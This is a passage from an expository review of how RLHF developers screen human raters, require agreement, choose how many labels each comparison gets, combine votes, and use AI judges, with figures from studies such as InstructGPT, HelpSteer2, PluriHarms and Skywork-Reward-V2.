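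Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on comparisons labelled by ChatGPT, using a version of DPO that accepts pairs with different prompts. On the summarisation task, an equal mix of same-prompt and cross-prompt pairs gave a win rate of 71.9% against the dataset's reference summaries, 4.2 points higher than DPO on the same number of same-prompt pairs. ChatGPT also judged the results, so the gain may partly reflect its own preferences. Simulation and one training experiment with AI labels support cross-prompt comparison, but neither involved training a model on cross-prompt judgments made by people.

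## Screening raters and requiring agreement

However a developer phrases the question, some raters will answer carelessly, and careful raters will disagree about some pairs. Many developers respond by excluding raters or pairs, using three different methods. In an admission test, candidates judge comparisons that the developer's own staff have already judged, and the developer admits those who match the staff often enough. In a consistency check, raters see some items twice, and the developer removes people who contradict themselves. Under an item-agreement rule, several raters judge each pair, and the developer drops the pairs they disagree on.

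The same rater can pass one of these thresholds and fail another. Suppose a rater prefers letter B because she thinks the threat of a lawsuit will get the deposit back. She fails the admission test if the developer's staff preferred letter A, but she passes the consistency check if she picks B again a week later. If two other raters pick A, a rule that requires unanimity discards the pair, including the two votes for A.

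### Early practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

For its 2020 summarization project, OpenAI hired freelancers and workers from two labelling companies. They judged a shared set of summaries during paid training, and the researchers kept those who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers' choices. After that, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare raters and dismiss the weakest.

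The InstructGPT team screened candidates by asking them to flag sensitive text, rank responses, write answers to sensitive prompts and name the groups whose sensitivities they understood. The team used "soft" cut-offs of 75% agreement with researchers on the first two tasks and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third, then made the final choice by judgment.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers chose people who wrote well and held varied, sophisticated conversations with the model, because they thought such people would also judge responses well. They did not filter anyone by agreement, although Coyne notes that the researchers banned a few people who provided very poor data. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good a use of resources as a smaller, more heavily checked one.

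| Project | Main test for raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization | Speed and agreement with researchers | 73% with researchers, 72% with each other |
| InstructGPT | Agreement with researchers, and writing | 72.6% with each other |
| Anthropic | Quality of conversations | About 63% with researchers |

Anthropic's lower figure is only weak evidence that admission tests work, because the projects used different tasks, and comparing summaries of one post is a narrower job than judging open conversation. The InstructGPT team also hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the test, and these raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. The two groups may have judged different responses, so the test probably did not lower agreement, but there is no sign that the test raised it.

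### What a 75% cut-off asks of a rater

A candidate's score on an admission test depends partly on luck. On a test of 50 comparisons, someone who would agree with the staff 70% of the time in the long run has a 22% chance of scoring at least 75%. Someone whose long-run rate is 80% has a 19% chance of scoring below 75%.

Raters' inconsistency also limits how often they can agree with anyone else. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s three-day retest, people chose the same side only 68% of the time. A person who picks their usual favourite four times in five would be this consistent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If a researcher and a rater had the same tastes and both wavered this much, they would agree on only 68% of comparisons, so a 75% cut-off would usually reject the rater.

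If the researcher makes the answer key by judging each test item several times and recording the option they choose most often, the same rater will match the key 80% of the time and will probably pass. A developer who wants a demanding cut-off therefore needs a carefully made key and should first measure how often its own staff agree. On one set of summaries, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the raters they had trained agreed with them 77% of the time.

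The 68% figure is rough because it comes from only 75 repeated comparisons. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 57% to 79%. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than a reversal. Because of the inconsistency, the researchers tested their models only on "much better" preferences, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one side.

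### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found contradictory ratings in existing datasets. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a request to override a reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 and a reworded version a score of 0.

To study what happens when a developer removes such raters, they used *PluriHarms*, a dataset in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people score 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

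$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers then split the raters at the median ratio. They repeatedly drew five raters from each half, and from the whole group, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

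The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points, but its appendix supports smaller effects. Using only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11%), while using only the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average scores, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

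These changes are still large, and they go in one direction because the more consistent raters gave higher harm scores. A developer who removed the less consistent raters would get a stricter dataset. But the changed labels are not necessarily better, and nobody trained a model on the filtered ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues call the effect on reward models an open question.

The result is hard to apply elsewhere for two reasons. Li and colleagues chose prompts mainly from the borderline range, where a small shift in scores can easily change the majority. They also deliberately varied the severity of the prompts, which can make the ratio misleading. Suppose a theme contains one mild prompt and one dangerous one. A rater who scores them 10 and 90 has a much higher variance within the theme than one who scores both 80, although the first rater may be judging more carefully. The filter may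 therefore remove some raters because they noticed differences in severity.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found no natural cut-off. The ratios formed a continuous spread, without separate groups of good and bad raters. Age, education, politics and similar traits did not predict the ratios well enough to screen people in advance.

Repeating identical items avoids the problem with themes. The paper recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With so few repeats, only a lenient cut-off is safe. With 20 repeated comparisons, a 70% cut-off would catch 94% of raters who answer at random, but it would also remove nearly half of the raters whose true consistency is 68%.

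OpenAI's summarization researchers ran the closest test of removing raters. Leaving out workers who agreed less with others did not improve their reward model, though they gave no figures. This result concerns agreement with other people, so it does not settle whether removing raters who contradict themselves would help.

### Dropping pairs that divide raters

Requiring raters to agree on each item increases the number of labels needed. If each rater picks the generally favoured response 84% of the time, as an agreement rate of 73% would imply for equally hard pairs, three raters will be unanimous on only 60% of pairs. Discarding the other 40% would raise the number of labels per retained pair from three to about five, but would reduce the share of wrong labels from 16% to less than 1%.

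Real pairs vary in difficulty, so requiring raters to agree mainly removes the hard ones. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students labelled preferences, and the developers dropped the 15% of samples on which the students could not reach a consensus. Removing disputed items automatically raises the agreement rate among the rest, so that rate is evidence of careful labelling only if the developer measures it before filtering.

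Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested item agreement directly. From the comparisons in OpenAI's summarization data that more than one person had judged, they built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. The sets contained the comparisons with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture that reflected the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

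The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model and the fastest improvement, with the random set close behind. The low-agreement set did clearly worst. Gooding and Mansoor show these accuracies only as curves, but they give numbers for a second test, in which they compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries. They used Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column averages the four qualities.

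| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with source | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The mixed set did best on coherence and relevance, which are hard for automatic measures to capture, but did poorly on whether a summary matched its source. On average, it tied with the high-agreement set, and the random sample beat both. The evidence against training only on near-ties is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a particular mixture.

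Gooding and Mansoor also used each reward model to train a small summarizer. The mixed set again did best and the low-agreement set worst, but they measured success with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. OpenAI's researchers found that ROUGE agreed with raters only about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, and about 50% on summaries from models trained with human feedback. This part of the experiment is therefore weak evidence of what readers would prefer.

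The experiment covers one dataset and one task, with no repeated runs. The test comparisons were a random sample, which favours training sets with a similar range of difficulty. Every training set had 2,000 comparisons, so the results show which 2,000 work best, but not whether a developer with a full dataset should delete the disputed ones.

OpenAI's researchers had tried something closer to that on the same data. Raters marked how confident they were in each choice, and the researchers found the confidence level above which each rater's labels would match the researchers' own 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful than the rest, but removing them made the reward model less accurate. Part of that loss may have come from having less data. But doubling the data added only about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so even a modest benefit from cleaner labels could have offset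 it.

### Why easy pairs agree more and teach less

Raters agree more when the two responses differ more in quality. In one of Gooding and Mansoor's examples, all 22 raters preferred a clear summary to a garbled one. In another, the raters split 11 to 11 between two equally good summaries of a question about a road trip. A reward model learns little from either comparison, because the first is obvious and the second has no reliable answer.

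A simple calculation shows why the most useful pairs lie in between. Suppose a reward model has to learn one number, w, the weight raters give to a quality such as politeness. If two letters differ by d in politeness, their scores differ by z = wd, and under the Bradley–Terry model a rater picks the politer letter with probability p = σ(z). Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one label reveals about w, is d²p(1 − p). The table sets w to 1.

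| Gap between the letters | Chance that two raters agree | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

When two letters are equally polite, a rater's choice between them provides no information about how much raters value politeness. When one is much politer, raters would choose it almost regardless of the exact weight they give politeness. Labels are most informative at a gap of about 2.4, where two raters agree about 85% of the time. Real responses differ in many ways at once, so 85% should not be treated as a target. However, keeping only unanimous pairs will tend to discard some of the most informative ones.

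Gooding and Mansoor suggest that developers could generate pairs with an obvious winner, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, and label them automatically. Raters could then spend their time on harder questions such as factual accuracy.

Another option is to give disputed pairs less weight instead of dropping them. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each rater's reliability and each pair's true label together, in alternating steps. Raters who often match the estimated labels gain influence, which changes the estimates, and the process repeats until it settles. Each pair's DPO loss then gets the weight

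$$\tilde{s}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda}+1\right)$$

Here H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and λ controls how sharply the weight changes. With equally reliable raters and λ = 0.5, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.98 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.53. The weight is never below 0.5, so disputed pairs keep considerable influence, although the method drops pairs whose most likely true label is a tie.

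Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training methods. But their method assumes each pair has one true preference for raters to find, so a person with stable but unusual tastes will look unreliable.

### Experts and general raters

Developers sometimes judge raters by how often they agree with experts. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human raters matched domain experts about 70% of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes how Menick and colleagues relied on a "super group" of raters who often agreed with experts.

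A 70% match between general raters and experts is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree with one another. If the experts agree 95% of the time, general raters are missing things that experts notice, but if they agree 70% of the time, general raters are doing as well as another expert would. In OpenAI's summarization project, trained raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The researchers' own agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, so some of their initial disagreement probably came from missed details or different readings of the task.

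The value of expertise also depends on what raters are asked to judge. A housing lawyer is more likely than other raters to notice that a letter to a landlord cites the wrong deadline, but has no special authority on whether its tone is too cold. Gooding and Mansoor cite earlier research in which crowd workers' judgments of summaries did not correlate with experts' judgments, and other work in which even experts needed meetings to reach reliable ratings. All of this evidence compares labels, so it does not show whether a model trained on expert labels would behave better than one trained on a larger number of cheaper labels.

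### When agreement is a sensible aim

Coyne argues that developers should decide what role raters play before choosing how to check them. Raters may apply the developers' standards to cases the developers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to help decide how the model behaves because they represent the wider population.

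| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | Is high agreement a sensible aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developers' judgment | People who judge as the developers would | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | No |
| Authority | A random or representative group | No |

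When raters check whether the landlord letter states the law correctly, disagreement means that someone is wrong. But if the goal is to measure what the public thinks of threatening a lawsuit, the rater who likes letter B is part of that public, and removing her makes the result less accurate.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Testing candidates for agreement with the researchers suits that aim. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data is closer to evidence, because its raters interpreted the two terms for themselves. Coyne warns developers against mixing the roles. If a company wants raters to reflect community standards, removing raters who disagree with its staff defeats that purpose.

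Vague instructions can also cause disagreement. The InstructGPT raters had to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne points out that this left unclear whose standards they should apply. Coyne recommends separating the questions and choosing suitable raters and checks for each. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that raters agreed on 69.0% of comparisons when asked about helpfulness, 66.5% when asked about safety, and 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. A 65% cut-off would therefore have accepted the separate helpfulness and safety labels but rejected the overall preference labels.

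Low agreement among representative raters can still come from carelessness. Attention checks and repeated items can detect carelessness without penalising unusual views, because they don't require raters to agree with the majority. But the PluriHarms results suggest that removing inconsistent raters can change which views prevail. A developer using a representative group should compare the average answers before and after removing any raters.

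### Whether any cut-off has been justified

No published experiment appears to justify any of these cut-offs. The InstructGPT team did not report comparing 75% with other values. Ghafouri and colleagues mostly counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which is roughly the normal variation in one person's scores. They did not test whether that limit improves a model. OpenAI's researchers tested the 80% confidence threshold on training data, and it made the reward model less accurate.

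No controlled experiment has evaluated admission tests for raters. Experiments on removing raters and on dropping disputed items used the same collection of summaries and mainly measured reward-model accuracy, which is a proxy. For now, the evidence supports removing raters who answer almost at random and avoiding datasets made up mostly of near-ties, but it gives little support for stricter rules.

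To justify a cut-off, a developer would need to collect labels from all candidates, including those who fail the admission test. The developer would then need to train models on the data kept at each of several thresholds, and on random subsets of the same sizes. People from outside the screened group should judge the final models, since raters chosen for sharing the developers' tastes will tend to prefer a model trained on those tastes.

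## How many labels per comparison and how to combine them

A developer who can pay for three labels can have three raters judge the same pair of responses or have them judge three different pairs. Repeating labels makes the judgment of each pair more reliable, while spreading them out covers more prompts and responses. When raters disagree about the same pair, most teams go with the majority. Simple arithmetic and an experiment on other kinds of data both favour spreading labels out, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches at equal cost on human preferences.

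### Three votes on one pair or one vote on three

Suppose each rater picks the better response with probability p = 0.75. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=0.422+0.422=0.844$$

The two extra labels therefore cut the error rate from 25% to about 16%. To compare that gain with the value of two more pairs, count a right label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The average label is then 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who tosses a coin. Averaging n labels leaves this signal unchanged but divides the variance of the random error by n, so a rough measure of the information in n labels is

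$$I=n(2p-1)^2$$

| Use of three labels | Chance that a label is right | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Three pairs, one label each | 75% | 0.75 |
| One pair, majority label | 84.4% | 0.47 |
| One pair, with the vote count kept | 96.4% if unanimous, 75% if split | 0.52 |

A 2–1 vote is no more reliable than a single rater, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. A majority label doesn't show whether the vote was split or unanimous, so a developer who keeps the vote count and weights pairs by it recovers a little information. However accurate the raters are, a majority label from three of them carries at most three quarters as much information as three separate pairs labeled once each.

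The arithmetic assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If all three miss the same wrong deadline in letter A, a vote can't correct the mistake. If raters always erred on the same pairs, the majority would be right only 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't correct a shared bias either. If raters all favour long letters, the model will learn to write long ones.

It also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If raters were right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 55% on the other half, a single label would still be right 75% of the time on average, but a majority of three would be right only 78.4% of the time. The gain is small because raters are seldom wrong on the easy pairs and only slightly better than chance on the hard ones.

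Two other simplifications make repeated labels look worse than they are. The calculation treats new pairs as free, but if preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label, perhaps because experts write the prompts, the majority vote is the better use of money. The formula also ignores the extra weight that DPO gives to pairs the model ranks wrongly, which can make a wrong label more harmful than the formula implies.

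### Comparisons at equal cost

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared the two uses of a budget on four language tasks, none of which involved preferences. It allowed 12,000 labels per task and simulated the labelling by drawing from existing datasets with several labels per example. The table shows scores averaged over two or three models and three random seeds.

| Task | 12,000 examples, one label each | 4,000 examples, majority of three | 10,000 examples, 1,000 relabelled | 12,000 examples, reference labels |
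|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Inference between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Single labels scored higher than majority labels in all 11 combinations of task and model. That consistency is more convincing than the gap in any one combination, because scores varied between seeds by about 1.5 points on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering. The reference labels in the last column would cost at least three times as much as the other options but added only 0.5 to 1.5 points over single labels.

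The relabelling column shows a compromise. Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples with the highest loss. This did slightly better than 12,000 single labels on every task. When they picked the 1,000 examples at random, the results were worse than with no relabelling, so the benefit came from choosing doubtful labels. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the high-loss labels differed from the reference label. High loss may be a less reliable sign of a wrong label in preference data, where it can also come from a rater with unusual tastes.

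Studies of labelling budgets for preference data have not tested how many labels each comparison should get. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found it better to label pairs with small predicted reward gaps and to spend more of the budget in early rounds of training. It used simulated raters and did not vary the number of labels per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton varied both the accuracy of their simulated raters and the number of labels, but did not test whether a fixed budget is better spent on more accurate labels or on more labels. Their Bradley–Terry reward models beat classification-based ones only when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, so the value of cleaner labels may depend on the training method.

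A search of published work found no experiment that compares these allocations at equal cost using human preference labels, so this choice belongs in the group with no controlled test found. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual votes behind MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Researchers could use these votes to compare 9,000 pairs with one vote each against 3,000 pairs with three votes each.

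### How HelpSteer selects its labels

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets combine repeated labels with heavy selection. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three raters score each response from 0 to 4. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored the response. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two.

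The team then kept the three ratings that agreed most, and its data vendor removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. A final filter dropped the 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. In all, the process discarded about half the ratings. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.47 in the first batch to 0.71 after rating selection, quality checks and clearer guidelines, and to 0.79 after the final filter.

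Some of that rise is automatic. If five raters choose between letters A and B by coin toss, at least three of them must match, so keeping the three most consistent votes always gives a unanimous result. With scores, the selection can also erase one side of a dispute. Suppose three raters give the letter that threatens a lawsuit scores of 0, 1 and 4, and two more give it 1 and 4. The average of all five is 2, but the three closest scores are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.7. The final filter would keep the letter as a clear failure, although two of the five raters gave it the top score.

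In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five raters judge how strongly they prefer one response in each pair to the other. The developers keep the three most similar ratings, average them and round the result. They drop the pair if those three ratings differ by more than two points, or if any rater marked both responses as invalid.

*HelpSteer2* reports that early tests showed agreement between raters to be crucial for training, but it gives no figures, and its main experiments do not compare the selected ratings with the full set. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 on RewardBench, against 66.1 for the same base model trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. But the newer dataset also had different prompts, responses from stronger models and a much larger pool of raters, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the repeated labels.

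A developer can check combined labels more fairly by comparing them with the vote of a rater who was left out. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) did this with HelpSteer3, using pairs on which all the other raters favoured the same response. The held-out rater agreed more often when the others' preference was stronger. The researchers also compared the final labels with the votes that had produced them, but did not count the resulting 100% agreement as evidence.

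### Why raters split

Outvoting a dissenting rater makes most sense if the dissent is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and the unfiltered HelpSteer2 votes. They counted a pair as contested if raters favoured different responses and at least one had a strong preference, which was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign several causes to a pair. Their agreement had a kappa of about 0.6.

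| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

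Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than raters' mistakes. The table supports a weaker claim, because the researchers judged how the two responses differed but did not ask the raters why they chose one. Raters may also split over two letters of different lengths because the letters are about equally good and each rater could have chosen either one. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people often changed their choices, which suggests that this happens regularly.

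*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that disagreement is partly predictable in its five datasets, including HelpSteer2. Random slips would not be predictable, although near-ties could be.

### Reward models on contested pairs

Training on every vote might preserve any information that disagreement carries. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training 8-billion-parameter reward models either on combined labels, such as the majority vote, or on all the individual labels. They measured each model's accuracy against the raters' votes on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They also measured how well each model distinguished strongly contested pairs from the rest, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

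| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, all labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
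| Five-way classifier, all labels | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

For the standard models, using all the labels made little difference to accuracy and did not help them detect contested pairs. It mainly lowered their confidence on all kinds of pairs. On MultiPref, the average probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave to the response it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs that raters agreed on, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most raters called a tie.

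Majority labels encourage overconfidence because they make a 3–1 vote look unanimous. Training on all votes preserves the split, but the model still has to predict opinions about new pairs from their text. If most raters like detail, the model learns to reward detail, and it may score a long letter clearly above a shorter one even when a large minority would dislike its length. A single score per letter also can't represent disagreement. Equal scores could mean that raters can't tell two letters apart or that they disagree sharply about which is better.

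Zhang and colleagues addressed this by giving each response's reward a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve:

$$r_A-r_B\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation ρ is higher when more raters call the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference. For two letters with equal means, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences if the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split evenly between the letters.

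This model was as accurate as the standard ones and better at finding contested pairs, though far from reliable. Zhang and colleagues did not use it to train a language model, so the evidence is limited to proxy measures.

A language model that asks for clarification when people's preferences differ would be difficult to test, because benchmarks often rely on AI judges, which could mark it down for asking. The AI judge in the study picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on, about the same as the 73.1% for pairs they agreed on.

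### Five ways of combining ratings

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of combining labels, using the same toxicity ratings as in their comparison of rating scales. There were 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, an average of 3.1 per response. The researchers used each method to turn the ratings into preference pairs, then trained the same seven language models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each set of pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

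| Method | What the training data keeps | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rating separately | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Single rating | The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but it also produced about three times as many training records. The larger dataset probably explains little of the gap, because averaging reduced toxicity nearly as much while giving each response only one label, as majority voting does. Dataset size could explain more of the poor result for full consensus, which excluded the roughly 85% of responses that participants disagreed about. The experiment had no random subset of the same size for comparison.

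Majority voting did barely better than using one rating, although it needed three times as many labels. On a five-point scale, three raters can easily give three different ratings, which leaves no majority, and breaking the tie at random amounts to using one rater's rating. Averaging uses all three. This result is a good reason to average graded ratings, but it is weaker evidence about choices between two options, where three votes always produce a majority if raters can't choose a tie.

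The raters' identity mattered less than how their ratings were combined. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's, compared with a difference of 0.084 between keeping all ratings and taking the majority. Raters within each demographic group also disagreed often, with alphas between 0.33 and 0.44, so demographics can explain only part of the disagreement.

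This is a single experiment on a narrow topic. It also provides limited evidence about pluralism because it measures toxicity, and a model can become less toxic without representing more points of view.

### Majority labels or the full vote

Majority labels suit questions with a right answer, where dissent is a mistake. They are also simple to use, and they did not reduce the reward models' accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

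When raters differ in taste, keeping their individual votes preserves the split and costs almost nothing once the developer has paid for them. But the trained model may still not reflect the split, because RLHF can amplify a small preference, as DPO did with the dated letters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer letter A to letter B, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. If the reward model fits the votes perfectly, the ideal trained model writes A 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% of the time when β is 0.1, a common training setting.

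A developer who wants a model's answers to match the spread of opinion needs a training method designed for that. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have tried to match a model's outputs to a distribution of human values. It also mentions other aims that may suit some uses better, such as letting users steer the model toward a particular viewpoint.

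For ordinary training data, a sensible default is to use most labels on new pairs and save some to recheck doubtful ones. The developer should also collect several votes on a random sample of pairs to measure how much raters disagree. Storing every vote separately lets later users combine them differently.

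## Using AI judges to select, assist or replace human raters

Having people label every pair several times is expensive, so many developers give part of the work to an AI judge. They often call this "AI prefiltering", but the term covers four arrangements. The table shows how each would apply to the two letters to the landlord.

| Use | What the AI judge does | Who decides between the letters |
|---|---|---|
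| Selecting | Picks the pairs that people should look at | A person, if the AI picks this pair |
| Assisting | Shows the rater a verdict, reasons or evidence | A person who has seen the AI's output |
| Routing | Labels some pairs and leaves the others to people | A person or the AI, depending on the pair |
| Replacing | Labels every pair | The AI |

Evidence that AI judges work well in one role, such as selecting pairs for people to label, doesn't show that they work well in another. A judge that is good at finding doubtful pairs may still mislead a rater who reads its verdict. Many projects also use AI in more than one role, which makes it hard to tell which use helped. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, AI models chose which pairs people should label first, helped people label them, and then labelled many more pairs without human raters.

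### How Skywork-Reward-V2 built its data

The Skywork team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million to train its reward models. People took part only in the first of two stages, which built up about a million pairs over eight rounds.

AI models first wrote five notes on each pair: the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, which qualities the user probably wants, and a guideline for judging that pair. For the landlord letters, a model might write in the guideline that the user asked for a short letter. Raters then labelled some of the pairs, starting with objective and uncontroversial ones, and corrected the notes as they went. The team used "gold" for the pairs that raters labelled and "silver" for the pairs that AI judges labelled.

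Each round then had three steps.

1. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, the team searched a pool of unverified pairs for similar ones, taking more of them where the reward model had done badly.
3. A group of AI judges labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The team combined repeated answers from each judge, then combined the results across judges.

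If the reward model gave the human-preferred response a probability p of winning, the number of similar pairs to retrieve was

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

A gold pair that the model ranked wrongly led to eight new pairs. A gold pair that it ranked correctly with a probability of 0.6 led to four, and a probability of 0.95 led to one.

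The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs, which already had labels. The team kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its label; otherwise, the AI judges relabelled it. The team also trained a separate reward model on human-verified pairs alone. A pair passed a further check only if its existing label matched that model's ranking and the verdict of either the AI judges or the first-stage model. People who examined samples agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models together had kept and 92% of those they had reversed.

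Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, did the human labelling. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each.

### What people added

To find out which steps mattered, the team trained reward models on different versions of the first round's data and averaged their benchmark scores. Curation by AI judges alone added 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human curation raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model. Adding human-labelled examples to the judges' prompt raised the score by 0.9 points over plain AI labelling, in a version that also included human curation.

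A further experiment varied what the raters had to work with. The same people labelled three sets of pairs, each under different conditions.

| What raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

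These results support using people with tools more strongly than using people alone. Under the full protocol, raters had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could also consult leading AI assistants but not leave the decision entirely to AI. For objective pairs, AI models had often marked each response correct or incorrect before the rater saw it. The team calls this process human annotation, but much of its benefit may come from the AI help.

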